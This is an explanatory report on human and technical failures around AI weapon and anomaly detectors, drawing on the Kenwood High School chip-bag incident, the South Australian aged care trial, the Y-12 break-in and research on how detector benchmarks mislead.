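People searching images miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, measured it in 141 students, who looked for a rotated T in displays of 24 similar shapes. The students' average score, their hit rate minus their false positive rate, was 56% in a block of trials where half the displays contained a T and 40% in a block where only a tenth did.

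Much of the effect seems to come from people giving up too soon. When targets were rare, the students who searched longer before answering "absent" tended to score better (correlation 0.79). In an earlier experiment that Peltier and Becker describe, three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them, so a site's miss rate may depend heavily on who is on duty.

When one display in ten contains a target, targets are still far more common than real threats among most camera alerts. Speed, Wooy and colleagues tested much rarer targets at Sandia National Laboratories (*Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science*, 2018). Each of 58 people viewed 1,000 displays over about two hours, with up to seven seconds for each. Depending on the group, 500, 100, ten or one of the displays contained a target, and the last display always did. Of the 14 people in the one-target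 group, one found it.

That result is striking, but with only 14 people, the true detection rate could be as high as a third. Rarity may also not be the only reason people missed the target, because nobody in the group with 100 targets found the last one either. Speed and colleagues could not explain this, though people might have been tired after two hours. The task was also hard. Even people who saw a target in every second display found only about half of them.

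*Characterizing Human Performance*, a later talk from the same laboratory (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021), cites academic experiments with targets in as few as 0.078% of displays, or about one in 1,300, and detection rates below 27%. A reviewer at the example site would see a similar rate, with one real alert in 1,100. If the detector flagged 90% of real threats and the reviewer recognized only 27% of those, just 24% of all threats would be both flagged and confirmed. Real threats may be even rarer among the images that Omnilert's first reviewers check for Baltimore County, because they also see the images that never reach the district's staff.

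Reviewing an alert differs from searching for a T, though. The software usually draws a box around the suspected gun, so the reviewer doesn't have to search the whole picture and has less chance to give up early. But the detector selects the pictures that look most like threats, so false alarms may be harder to tell from real threats than random pictures would be.

Speed and colleagues tried to test something closer to this job. Participants reviewed alarms from a simulated fence, using video from five seconds before and after each alarm, a live view and an overhead map. Birds, other animals and weather caused the false alarms. The researchers wanted professional guards but could recruit only 12 people from the laboratory's general staff, and the attackers were too easy to spot. As expected, participants still leaned toward "no threat" when attacks were rare. The study is weak evidence about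 how many attacks a guard would miss, but it suggests that a reviewer's standard of proof can shift with experience.

Making reviewers more careful is difficult. Peltier and Becker describe seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased detection. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that people became more willing to answer "present" rather than better at telling whether a target was there.

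The alert can also influence the reviewer. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, gave 152 people without medical expertise 300 mammograms each, 30 of which contained a simulated cancer. A computer message flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so only 18% of the warnings were right. Participants knew the messages were sometimes wrong but still relied on them too much. Such over-reliance causes people to miss more unflagged cancers and to report more cancers that aren't there. Participants missed fewer cancers when the message was a definite "Cancer Present" and appeared only on suspicious images.

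The box an AI camera draws around a suspected threat could lead a reviewer to accept a false alarm or miss a real gun. If the box surrounds an umbrella, the reviewer might accept the umbrella as a gun, and if it surrounds the wrong person, the reviewer might dismiss the alert without noticing the gun next to that person.

### Does attention collapse after 22 minutes?

People also get worse at watching for rare events as a shift goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and Mackworth first measured it in 1948. *The Human Ceiling*, a white paper from Ambient AI, which sells camera software, says the decline starts after 15 to 30 minutes. In one experiment that the white paper cites, operators detected fewer staged events when they had more screens to watch, about 84% on nine monitors and 64% on sixteen.

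Camera operators don't all decline in the same way. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, Donald (2015) tested 31 novices and 42 working operators. They detected half of the target behaviors and raised many false alarms. Novices and operators with general duties got worse over time, but specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* (Donald and Donald, 2014), which seems to cover the same people, describes the task as 90 minutes of security footage from heavy industry. Donald and Donald found that people managed their attention in quite different ways.

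Vendors often make the much stronger claim that operators miss 95% of what happens on screen after 22 minutes. Dhi, which sells camera software, says people watching several feeds lose 95% of their visual attention within 22 minutes, and attributes this to unnamed "security studies". Avigilon's *Enhancing Human Attention Span With Self-Learning Video Analytics* (2023) gives the time as 20 minutes, says guards miss "up to 95 percent of all activity", and cites Green (1999).

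Green's work is a guide to school security equipment, available from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. Its chapter on video describes experiments at Sandia about 20 years earlier, in which people watched monitors for several hours a day. Green writes that after only 20 minutes, most people's attention had fallen "to well below acceptable levels", but gives no percentage and doesn't explain how the experimenters measured attention or what level they considered acceptable. The passage therefore supports a decline after about 20 minutes, but not the figures of 95% and 22 minutes.

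People in the security industry have asked where the numbers come from. In the IPVM discussion, one commenter claimed that attention halves every 20 minutes, and others asked for the author and year of a study. The commenter promised French references but later wrote that they hadn't arrived. The 95% figure does appear in Peltier and Becker's paper, but as the highest miss rate among airport baggage screeners, not as the miss rate of people who have watched cameras for 22 minutes.

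Donald's results are also hard to reconcile with the claim. If operators detected everything for the first 22 minutes of a 90-minute session and only 5% after that, they would detect 28% of the target behaviors overall, assuming the behaviors were spread evenly. That estimate is generous, since nobody would expect operators to be perfect at the start, yet the people Donald tested detected 50%.

Even if the claim were true, it would apply only to people watching live video without alerts. The guide treats this as a poor use of school staff and suggests using an alarm to direct a guard's attention to the screen. Declining attention is therefore a reason to use alerts. A reviewer who waits for alerts doesn't have to notice an intruder unaided, but still has to treat each picture as a possible threat, even after seeing a thousand others.

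### How a canceled alert brought police to Kenwood

Armed police came to Kenwood High School even though reviewers had dismissed the false alarm within two minutes. The timeline mostly follows Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Details marked "alleged" come from a lawsuit by Taki Allen and the three friends who were with him, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

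| Time on October 20, 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6:30 p.m. | Allen and his friends wait outside for a ride home after football practice (alleged). |
| Shortly before 7:04 | The software flags Allen with a confidence score of 90% (alleged). Omnilert's monitoring team approves the picture and forwards it within seconds. |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out for review. |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it. The system sends a cancellation notice to everyone who received the alert. |
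| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer and sends a screenshot (alleged). The officer calls the local precinct. |
| 7:21 | A dispatcher sends officers to the school (alleged). |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives. |

The alleged 90% is the detector's score, not the chance that Allen had a gun.

In body-camera footage described in WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, officers order several people to the ground, then handcuff and search Allen. Allen said they found only the chip bag he had put in his pocket after finishing his snack. According to Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that at least six police cars came and that officers handcuffed and searched all four students. CBS News reports that police detained all four but searched only one.

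Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the cancellation had not stopped the police. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector general found that zooming in on Allen's hand on a phone screen, as the principal did, could make someone miss the text canceling the alert. The principal also tried to reach the district's safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after hearing that police had cleared the school grounds.

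The district told investigators that it had trained principals and assistant principals in person before activating the system. Investigators could not confirm this because they received no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given nobody individual training.

The inspector general recommended that the district train its executive staff and the police twice a year and review how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained administrators and police in November.

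The number of recipients matters because any of them can call the police. Suppose each of fifteen recipients has a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting a canceled alert. If they act independently, about one canceled alert in 67 will reach the police. With five recipients, it would be about one in 200. Better training and a clearer cancellation message could achieve the same reduction by making each person less likely to report a canceled alert.

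It is less clear why the police didn't stop the response themselves. A police sergeant was one of the people who canceled the alert, according to the lawsuit, and the first officer arrived 17 minutes later. The students' lawyer asked WMAR-2 News why none of the ten police recipients had told the responding officers. One possible reason is that the precinct heard about the alert by phone. The cancellation went to people who had received the original message, so it would not automatically have reached anyone who heard about the alert secondhand.

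### Disagreements about the picture and the principal

People who saw the picture disagreed about whether it looked like a gun. Omnilert's spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that it still did to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. Allen replied, also to the Banner, that it looked "in no sort of way" like a gun (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). Several officers at the scene also thought it looked more like a bag, but they discussed the picture only after searching Allen.

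The inspector general said the software had reacted to Allen's hand. This partly overlaps with the company's explanation, which included how Allen held the bag. Investigators described an unidentified object held at a slight angle near the hip or pocket, sticking out slightly beyond Allen's fingers. If the hand was the main cause, a phone held the same way might also trigger an alert, and adding pictures of shiny bags to the training data would not prevent that. Omnilert has declined to publish the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge which explanation fits better or whether its reviewers made an understandable mistake.

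Allen's grandfather has also asked whether the principal would have called the police if Allen and his teammates, who are Black, had been white. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which doesn't consider a person's race or gender. That finding can't settle the grandfather's question, because the principal decided to call after the software issued its alert.

The students filed their lawsuit on November 17, 2026, against Omnilert, the school board, the county, the principal, other officials and police officers. They allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest and negligence, among other claims. They want the court to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on the allegations. Omnilert apologized to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district and the police declined to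 comment to WMAR-2 News.

The lawsuit alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, while the inspector general says the principal overlooked it. These accounts call for different remedies. A clearer message would help a principal who missed the cancellation, but one who saw it and disagreed would need to know whether principals have the authority to overrule the safety staff. The lawsuit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. If so, they skipped a last chance to check the alert.

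### The clarinet that passed a vendor's reviewers

Verification seems to have failed at an earlier stage at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes' software flagged a student's clarinet as a gun, and the school went into a "code red" lockdown while administrators and police responded. Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company's human review "apparently failed", since its analysts are supposed to confirm an alert before the school hears about it.

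OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* instead describes the lockdown as automatic. If so, the analysts might not have had a chance to stop it. But an AI system wrote the OECD entry, and its description conflicts with ZeroEyes' usual procedure, so Jacobs's account is more likely.

The principal asked parents in a message to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. This implies that the student was holding the clarinet like a gun, which may be one reason a reviewer approved the picture. An analyst with a still image and a few seconds to decide could reasonably prefer a needless lockdown to a missed shooting, although a teacher in the corridor would probably have recognized the clarinet.

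This incident does not show how often ZeroEyes' reviewers make such mistakes. The company has released little data on its accuracy, and the school district, which pays $250,000 for the service, gave reporters no figures on false alarms or confirmed threats. Analysts may also have dismissed thousands of harmless images that, unlike the lockdown over a clarinet, did not make the news.

### Too little belief and too much

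Under the cry-wolf effect, a long run of false alarms should make everyone more skeptical. Some of the officers at Kenwood apparently were skeptical. According to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, one allegedly told the students that "AI is not the best" and another swore about "Omnilerts". They said this after the search, so their doubts may have been new. Any earlier distrust of the system didn't stop them from arriving with guns drawn.

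How people act on an alert depends on whether they believe it and on what could happen to them if they are wrong. A guard with patrols to finish has a reason to dismiss alerts. A principal may expect to be blamed forever for ignoring one real gun, and calling the school's police officer takes only a minute. A patrol officer who discounts a report of a weapon could be shot. The same low precision can therefore lead the guard to dismiss a real threat and the principal to report a false one. At Kenwood, four students who had no say in the false report bore most of the harm from it.

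This makes verification hard to fix with a single instruction. If a site tells reviewers to forward any doubtful alert, they will probably dismiss fewer real threats but send police to more harmless scenes. Omnilert's rule that a canceled alert must stay canceled would have prevented the police response at Kenwood. But if the safety staff had mistaken a real gun for a bag of chips, the same rule would have barred the principal from calling the police.

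## Cases in which a real event went unanswered

The aged care trial in South Australia is the documented case that most closely fits the concern that false alarms from AI cameras will lead people to miss a real event. Other well-known failures fit it only partly. The table compares five cases by whether the system raised an alert, whether anyone had time to act on it, and what part earlier false alarms played.

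| Case | Alert for a real event | Time to act | Role of earlier false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged care trial, 2021–22 | Yes | Probably enough | Probably large |
| Y-12 nuclear site, 2012 | Yes, several | Enough | Possible, among many other causes |
| White House, 2014 | Yes, but silent at the entrance | Under 30 seconds | None known |
| Antioch High School, 2025 | No | n/a | None |
| Hempfield Area High School, 2026 | No real event reported | n/a | The school switched the system off |

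### The aged care trial in South Australia

SA Health, the state health department, ran the trial from March 2021 to March 2022 at Northgate House, a residential mental health service, and at the aged care unit of Mount Pleasant District Hospital. The system used cameras and microphones in common areas and in the bedrooms of residents who agreed. InnovationAus reports that residents or their guardians consented in 41 of 57 cases.

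The trial followed a 2015 case in which a hidden camera recorded a carer abusing a resident at an Adelaide nursing home. The software therefore looked for violence as well as falls, screams and calls for help. According to InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial*, the "violence" alerts made staff uncomfortable because they implied that staff were abusing residents, and the project later relabeled them "assist". The system monitored the same staff who had to answer its alerts, so they had a reason to dislike it besides its errors.

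When the software registered an event, it sent a text message to a monitoring center outside the homes, and an operator there phoned the care staff. Alalouff reports in *AI video surveillance care home trial produced too many false alarms* that these operators saw no footage. They could not verify an alert, so a carer had to stop work and walk to the room to find out whether anything had happened. The system saved a recording of each event, from 90 seconds before it to five minutes after, as an audit trail.

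SA Health and the two homes had expected up to ten false alerts a day and got about three times as many, according to iTnews. Over a year, 12,000 alerts come to one every 88 minutes at each home. If each took five minutes to check, staff at each home would have spent about 80 minutes a day on them. The alerts probably came in bunches, because crouching carers set off many of them, and carers are likely to crouch most when they are washing and dressing residents. Nobody is free to check alerts at those times. Staff complained that answering alerts took time away from caring for residents and giving out medicines.

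In October 2021 the project responded to the unexpected number of alerts by adding a "sit fall" alert that recognized crouching. Kneeling carers set this off too, so the number of false alerts jumped. The project also turned down the microphones to allow for background noise, which may have made quiet calls for help harder to detect, and added cameras to cover blind spots.

Partway through the trial, staff became able to pause the alerts. They did so 18 times, according to the Australian news site Crikey. A pause blocks real alerts along with false ones, so the risk of missing a real event grows with the length of the pause.

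By the final months, staff could no longer respond to every alert. PwC, which evaluated the trial, found at least one real fall among the unanswered alerts. Each recording continues for five minutes after the event, so an auditor who watched them all could count how often a resident fell and nobody came within that time.

The state's health minister, Chris Picton, compared the staff's response to the story of the boy who cried wolf, but PwC's statement that staff were "no longer able to respond to every alert" sounds more like overload than disbelief. Disbelief probably contributed too, because the alerts had been almost worthless for months. From July to December 2021, the system detected less than 2% of actual events, according to Alalouff. If the two homes together had one real event a day and false alerts arrived at a steady rate all year, at most about one alert in 1,600 would have been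 real, and most carers could have answered every call for six months without finding a resident on the floor.

From January to March 2022, the system detected 22% of actual events. On the same assumptions, about one alert in 150 would have been real. The alerts were therefore becoming more likely to be real at about the time staff stopped answering all of them. Staff may have been judging alerts by the system's past record, as people do with alarms in laboratory experiments, or they may have been tired and run out of time.

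The detector's misses were a bigger problem than the unanswered alerts. Even in the last three months, the detector raised no alert for 78% of real events, so answering every alert could have brought help in only 22% of cases. Crikey's statement that the system accurately detected real falls and calls for help can be true of only a minority of them.

PwC did not assess the capability of the technology. It said the project may have underestimated the time needed to adapt the system to aged care, and it suggested more testing in realistic conditions before anyone tried such a system across a whole home. The four-month calibration phase had caused delays and shortened the active trial, according to the Parliament of South Australia.

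Poor preparation may explain some of the staff's reaction. Only a third of staff said they had felt at least a bit ready when the trial began, and some who joined later didn't know it was under way. At the end of the trial, 70% of staff said it had not improved their ability to respond to safety events. The false alerts bothered residents less than staff; most residents were untroubled by them, and some found the extra attention comforting.

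PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse, probably because staff kept doing their usual rounds and so found most falls without it. Others have drawn firmer conclusions. Picton, whose party had been in opposition when the trial began, called it "botched". The new opposition's spokesperson on ageing replied that some patients were "over attended to", but that this was better than doing nothing. Dementia Australia's *Review into Technology and CCTV in aged care South Australia* (2022) says the trial suggests that video surveillance may disrupt care and so lower its quality. That fits the staff's complaints about lost time but goes further than PwC's overall finding.

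The trial did not establish whether false alarms had changed how staff thought about alerts. Slater (2022), writing for COTA SA, an older people's organization that had supported the trial, says in *The Use of Surveillance and Monitoring Technology in Aged Care* that the technology proved unfit for purpose "at this stage." Her questions for future evaluations include whether responding to false alarms detracts from care or creates complacency. Governments spent A$839,564 on the project, about 7% over budget, and the equipment stayed in both homes but was switched off.

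### The break-in at Y-12

The US government's Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year. Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences and reached the building where the plant keeps its weapons-grade uranium. *Y-12 cameras weren’t working, guards failed to react, federal letter says* (Huotari, 2012) identifies them as Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun; Michael Walli, 63; and Greg Boertje-Obed, 57. They spray-painted slogans on the building, splashed it with blood and hammered on its wall.

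Most of the alarms came from conventional sensors along the fences, not from AI cameras, and a great many were false. Representative Jim Cooper of Tennessee complained of an alarm system that gave "hundreds of false alarms a day" at a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Security* (2013). He was arguing that the contractor owed taxpayers a refund, and he didn't cite a count to support the figure.

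On the night of the break-in, the intruders triggered three types of alarm, according to contractor documents described by the Times Free Press. The contractor wrote that the alarms "suggested a pathway was being followed". The site's rules required guards to send a patrol to the point of the break-in.

The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes a much weaker response:

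- Guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off but did not promptly send an officer to look.
- A fixed camera that covered the area had been out of service for about six months.
- One guard checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules didn't allow for this purpose, and failed to notice the intruders even though the camera showed them.
- Another guard silenced a local alarm without looking outside.
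- Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up in the dark without warning.
- The officer who eventually drove to the building took a phone call in the car and noticed the intruders only when they walked up and "surrendered".

A senior security official at the agency that oversees Y-12 told the inquiry that false alarms and the overuse of "compensatory measures" may have contributed to complacency among the guards. These measures are substitutes for broken equipment, such as sending a guard to look at an area whose camera has failed.

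The Office of Inspector General also attributed the complacency to unjustified confidence in the site's security. The two explanations are compatible, because a guard could assume both that any particular alarm was a deer and that nobody would ever get into Y-12.

Other writers blame false alarms more directly. Gusterson (2015) says wildlife set off the motion detectors so often that guards assumed all alarms were false. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, says guards ignored the alarms because false ones were routine and the cameras watching the area were broken. One guard used a camera to look for the cause, and an officer arrived, about 20 minutes later by POGO's account, so "ignored" is too strong. But the guard who silenced an alarm without looking outside acted much as both accounts would suggest.

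Broken cameras and false alarms also made each other worse. A guard with a working camera can dismiss an alarm caused by a deer in seconds, but if the camera is broken, somebody has to drive out. Gusterson reports that 20% of the site's cameras were not working that night. If 200 false alarms a day came evenly from all parts of the site, 40 would need a patrol, and at 15 minutes each they would take ten hours of a guard's time every day. The problem was more extreme in the aged care homes, where staff had to check every alert in person.

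Even guards who distrusted single alarms had good reason to believe this set. Suppose 100 sensors produce 200 false alarms a day at random. Each sensor then has about a 0.7% chance of giving a false alarm in any given five minutes. Three false alarms in the order an intruder would reach the sensors, each within five minutes of the last, would occur by chance only about once every 100 days. False alarms are less random in practice, since a deer also follows a path and wind can shake a whole fence, but a sequence like this still deserves much more attention than one alarm. According to Huotari, a federal official wrote to the contractor criticizing the site's plans for responding to multiple alarms as inadequate.

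Many of the other causes had little to do with false alarms. One company maintained the cameras while another employed the guards. The site gave camera repairs a lower priority and tested only whether a device sent a picture, not whether all its features worked. One of the untested features would probably have exposed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone. The guards' employer had also cut patrols to save money. At the congressional hearing, witnesses stressed a poor security culture, unclear responsibility and federal officials who felt unable to make contractors repair equipment.

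A review in May 2012 found that Y-12's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. The Office of Inspector General did not dispute this but noted that the review had covered only the alarm system. Two months after the review, the sensors detected the intruders, but the people and equipment that should have handled the alarms failed. After the break-in, the site started adding barriers, introduced features to reduce false alarms and repaired cameras, one of which broke again within days.

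### What the later audit found at Y-12

Three years later, the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's audit *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when the site began using a new alarm system, Argus. Argus, which was more sensitive than the system it replaced, was installed as part of a project costing more than $50 million. To save money, the site kept its old sensors and wiring.

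The changeover began around the end of 2011, about seven months before the break-in, so the rise in false and nuisance alarms may have affected the guards on duty that night. But it was probably too small to have greatly changed their attitude. False and nuisance alarms averaged more than 35% of all alarms over the 27 months from May 2012 to July 2014. If their share was 35% after their number rose by a quarter, and the number of other alarms stayed the same, their share before the rise was about 30%.

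Y-12's false alarm share of 35% isn't comparable with the higher figures for AI cameras. Intruders at Y-12 are extremely rare, so nearly all the remaining 65% must have had harmless causes too, such as authorized work or tests that the site counted separately. For a guard watching for intruders, almost every alarm was false. Most of the 27 months also came after the break-in, when the site was trying to reduce false alarms, so the average may understate how many there were before it.

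Operators told the auditors that repeated false and nuisance alarms distracted them and made them less efficient. The new system also slowed them because its maps showed unnecessary details such as parking lots and its location labels differed from the ones they knew. By October 2011, before the changeover, staff had listed almost 200 problems, 36 of them critical, and the project manager had put off dealing with them until the system was running. An operator who responded slowly in 2012 may therefore have been searching a cluttered map rather than doubting the alarm.

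The Office of Inspector General warned that prolonged high rates of false alarms could damage operators' morale and urged managers to keep operators from becoming complacent, but its audit did not measure whether operators had missed real alarms or answered them late. False alarms plausibly contributed to the Y-12 failure, particularly to the silenced alarm. They don't explain why a guard overlooked intruders who were visible on a screen, or why an officer sat in a car beside the intruders without noticing them.

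### The silent alarm at the White House

On September 19, 2014, Omar Gonzalez, who had a knife, climbed the White House fence and reached the front doors in less than 30 seconds. *White House intruder made it farther inside than previously revealed* (Scuiletti, 2014) reports that someone had muted an alarm near the entrance, and that without its warning the guard there couldn't lock the door in time. Gonzalez got as far as the East Room.

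The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *2014 White House Fence Jumping Incident* (2016) says the Secret Service had installed units without audible alarms a year before the incident, at the request of its own personnel, to limit panic and disruption inside the building. The review gives this as the reason for the muted alarm, rather than too many false alarms. Faulty radios, bushes that blocked officers' view and an alarm too quiet to hear over the noise of the control center also delayed the response.

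Many officers didn't know that the alarms inside were silent. Not knowing this can be more dangerous than distrusting an alarm, because an officer who expects a sound will take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

### A detector switched off and weapons that raised no alert

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania stopped using an AI weapons detector in November 2026 because it raised too many false alarms. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the detector used small sensors near the school's entrances, rather than cameras, to measure how people and the things they carried changed Wi-Fi signals. The software had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

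The school had hoped the detector would reach 95% accuracy, and might then have made it the main security system. The superintendent said it was "not near 95%". Even 95% could have been far too low. If 1,000 students came in each morning and the system wrongly flagged 5% of them, staff would face 50 false alarms before the first lesson.

TechSpot reports no missed weapon at Hempfield, and the school still uses a walk-through detector from before the trial. The developer, CurvePoint, said Hempfield was a test site rather than an operational deployment. Switching the system off therefore probably reduced the school's protection only slightly. The same decision would be riskier at a school that had replaced its older detectors with the new system.

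During the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Omnilert's gun detection software issued no alert because the gun never came into view of a camera running the software. False alarms played no known part in the failure. Omnilert told Undark that it has since advised schools to turn on gun detection on every eligible camera where feasible, which would help only if a gun is visible.

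An alert might also have come too late. The student fired ten shots in 17 seconds. Undark reports that a system of this kind is supposed to take less than five seconds from capturing an image to dispatching officers, but staff at Kenwood took up to two minutes just to review and cancel an alert. Even a detector that never raised false alarms could have done little for the people in the cafeteria unless a camera had captured the gun well before the first shot.

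A detector can also miss a weapon. Police say that in 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in a backpack through entry scanners made by Evolv, another AI security company, and later attacked a classmate with it. The school district replaced the scanners with traditional metal detectors.

### Why false alarms are easy to blame afterward

Where real threats are rare, nearly every alarm system has a long record of false alarms. Investigators of a missed threat will therefore almost always find false alarms in the months before it, whether or not those alarms contributed to the failure. At Y-12, for example, investigators would have found many false alarms even if the guards had believed every alarm and the broken camera had been the only cause of the failure.

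Better evidence would come from comparing responses to real alerts at the same site before and after the number of false alarms changed. When Y-12 introduced Argus, false alarms rose by about a quarter within a short time, but intrusions were not regular enough to compare responses. The South Australian trial comes closer. Staff answered fewer alerts as the trial went on, and PwC linked this to the workload from false alerts. But the trial had no comparable home without the system, so tiredness or staff shortages could also have contributed.

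Many such failures would leave no visible trace, so the shortage of documented cases doesn't show that they are rare. Even the unanswered fall in South Australia might have stayed hidden if SA Health had not hired PwC to evaluate the trial. Staff would have found the resident on their rounds, and the home could have recorded an ordinary fall.

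## How detectors are tested

Testers can count the threats a detector misses because someone has marked every threat in the test footage, whereas missed threats can't be counted from an alert log. But many published test scores are of little use for estimating how many false alarms a site would get.

### What AUC measures

Researchers usually report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen threat frame scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a perfect detector gets 1 and one that guesses at random gets 0.5.

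Suppose a detector gives three threat frames scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless frames scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each threat frame with each harmless one gives 12 pairs. The threat frame scores higher in ten of them, all except 0.6 against 0.7 and 0.4 against 0.7. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the threat frame scores higher, which here is 10/12, or 0.83.

This calculation doesn't involve a threshold, but a site has to choose one, and two detectors with the same AUC can then behave very differently. Suppose detector A scores 90% of threats above every harmless event and the other 10% below all of them, while detector B scores every threat above 90% of harmless events and below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.9. At the earlier example site, with a million harmless events a day, detector A can catch 90% of threats without any false alarms, but detector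 B can't catch any without raising 100,000 a day.

A detector with a very high AUC can still produce many false alarms. The example detector with a d′ of 5.5 has an AUC above 0.9999 whether its threshold is set to produce 100 false alarms a day or one every 100 days. Unlike precision, AUC also doesn't depend on how rare threats are.

Tests are more useful when they fix the number of false alarms and report the miss rate. A school that can review ten false alarms a day needs to know what share of guns the detector misses when its threshold is set to produce that many. By this measure, detector A misses 10% of threats and detector B misses all of them.

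### Comparing frames from different cameras

Researchers normally pool the frames from all their test videos before calculating AUC, which measures how often a detector scores a frame showing a crime above a normal one. Most of these comparisons are between frames from different cameras, so a detector can score well partly by recognizing the kinds of recording in which crimes tend to appear. At a real site, it has to score an intruder above the ordinary activity on the same camera.

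Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, tested 16 recent detectors on UCF-Crime, a widely used collection of real surveillance videos of events such as robberies, fights and road accidents. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 when they pooled frames from all the videos, and from 0.68 to 0.87 when they compared only frames from the same video.

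The same detector ranked first on both measures, but some others ranked differently. DSANet had a higher pooled AUC than one version of Pi-VAD (0.894 against 0.880) but a much lower AUC within videos (0.698 against 0.778).

Small differences in pooled AUC may also be due to chance. UCF-Crime has only 290 test videos, so Abdulaziz and Bondarev redrew the set at random 1,000 times to see which differences persisted. Among six detectors built on the same video encoder, no two differed reliably in pooled AUC. Yet recent papers have claimed improvements of half a percentage point or less on this test.

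On footage where nothing unusual happened, all the detectors also gave systematically different scores to videos with different resolutions and color encodings. A site that uses one threshold for old and new cameras might therefore get most of its false alarms from one type of camera. The effect mostly canceled out in the pooled AUC, so a buyer who looked only at that score would miss it.

### Scoring frames and scoring events

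Researchers usually calculate AUC frame by frame, so it doesn't measure how many alerts an operator would get. If a detector checks ten frames a second and wrongly flags 360 frames in an hour, its false positive rate per frame is 1%, whether the operator gets one false alarm lasting 36 seconds or 360 separate ones.

In *From Frames to Events*, Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026) scored three posture-based detectors by frame and by event. For the event scores, they joined consecutive flagged frames into events and compared these with the real ones. A detection counted as correct if the time it shared with a real event was at least 20% of the total time covered by either.

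On the NWPUC test videos, the three detectors had frame AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64. They found 54% to 62% of the 137 real events, but only about one in ten of their detections was correct. If the footage ran at 25 frames a second, the detector that found the most events raised about 180 false alarms an hour. Smoothing the scores and discarding very short detections raised the share of correct detections by only about one percentage point.

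Event precision also depends heavily on the footage. On a different dataset, HuVAD, a detector called STG-NF had a frame AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, yet 39% of its detections were correct. On NWPUC, its frame AUC was higher, at 0.62, but fewer than 10% of its detections were correct. Real events were about five times as frequent in HuVAD as in NWPUC, so a detection was more likely to overlap with one by chance.

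The overlap rule can also penalize a useful alert. Suppose an intruder is in view for 20 seconds and the system raises an alert that lasts only the first three. The overlap is 15%, so the test counts the alert as a false alarm and the intruder as a miss, even though the alert began as soon as the intruder appeared.

### An audit on unfamiliar footage

Researchers often test a detector on the same cameras that supplied its training footage. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) examined how detectors perform on footage from other cameras.

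The audit used four image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) and four public video datasets, mostly of pedestrians on campuses. For each dataset, Rashidi stored the encoded frames from footage where nothing unusual happened. The detector then scored each test frame by how much it differed from the five most similar stored frames.

The mean AUC was 0.704 when the stored frames and the test frames came from the same set, and 0.499, no better than guessing, when they came from different sets. The best single result was 0.901, for the encoder DINOv2 on the Ped2 set. With the same stored frames, DINOv2 scored 0.350 on another set, ShanghaiTech. A score that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated harmless frames as stranger than the unusual ones.

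Rashidi also reports a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour at the threshold that catches 90% of unusual frames. At the assumed rate of ten frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so the detector flagged about 89% of harmless frames. Rashidi describes this as roughly nine alarms every second, but any system with a grouping rule would send the operator far fewer alerts, because most of the flagged frames would merge into a few very long alarms. If the system repeated an alert every five minutes while an alarm lasted, the operator would get about 12 an hour.

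Such a system would still be useless, because the alarm would be on almost all the time whether or not anything was happening. On unfamiliar footage, the median was 32,456 harmless frames flagged per hour. Flagging 90% of frames at random would also catch 90% of the unusual ones, and it would flag about as many harmless frames (32,400 per hour). On familiar footage, the median was 26,406, or 73% of harmless frames, which is also far too many.

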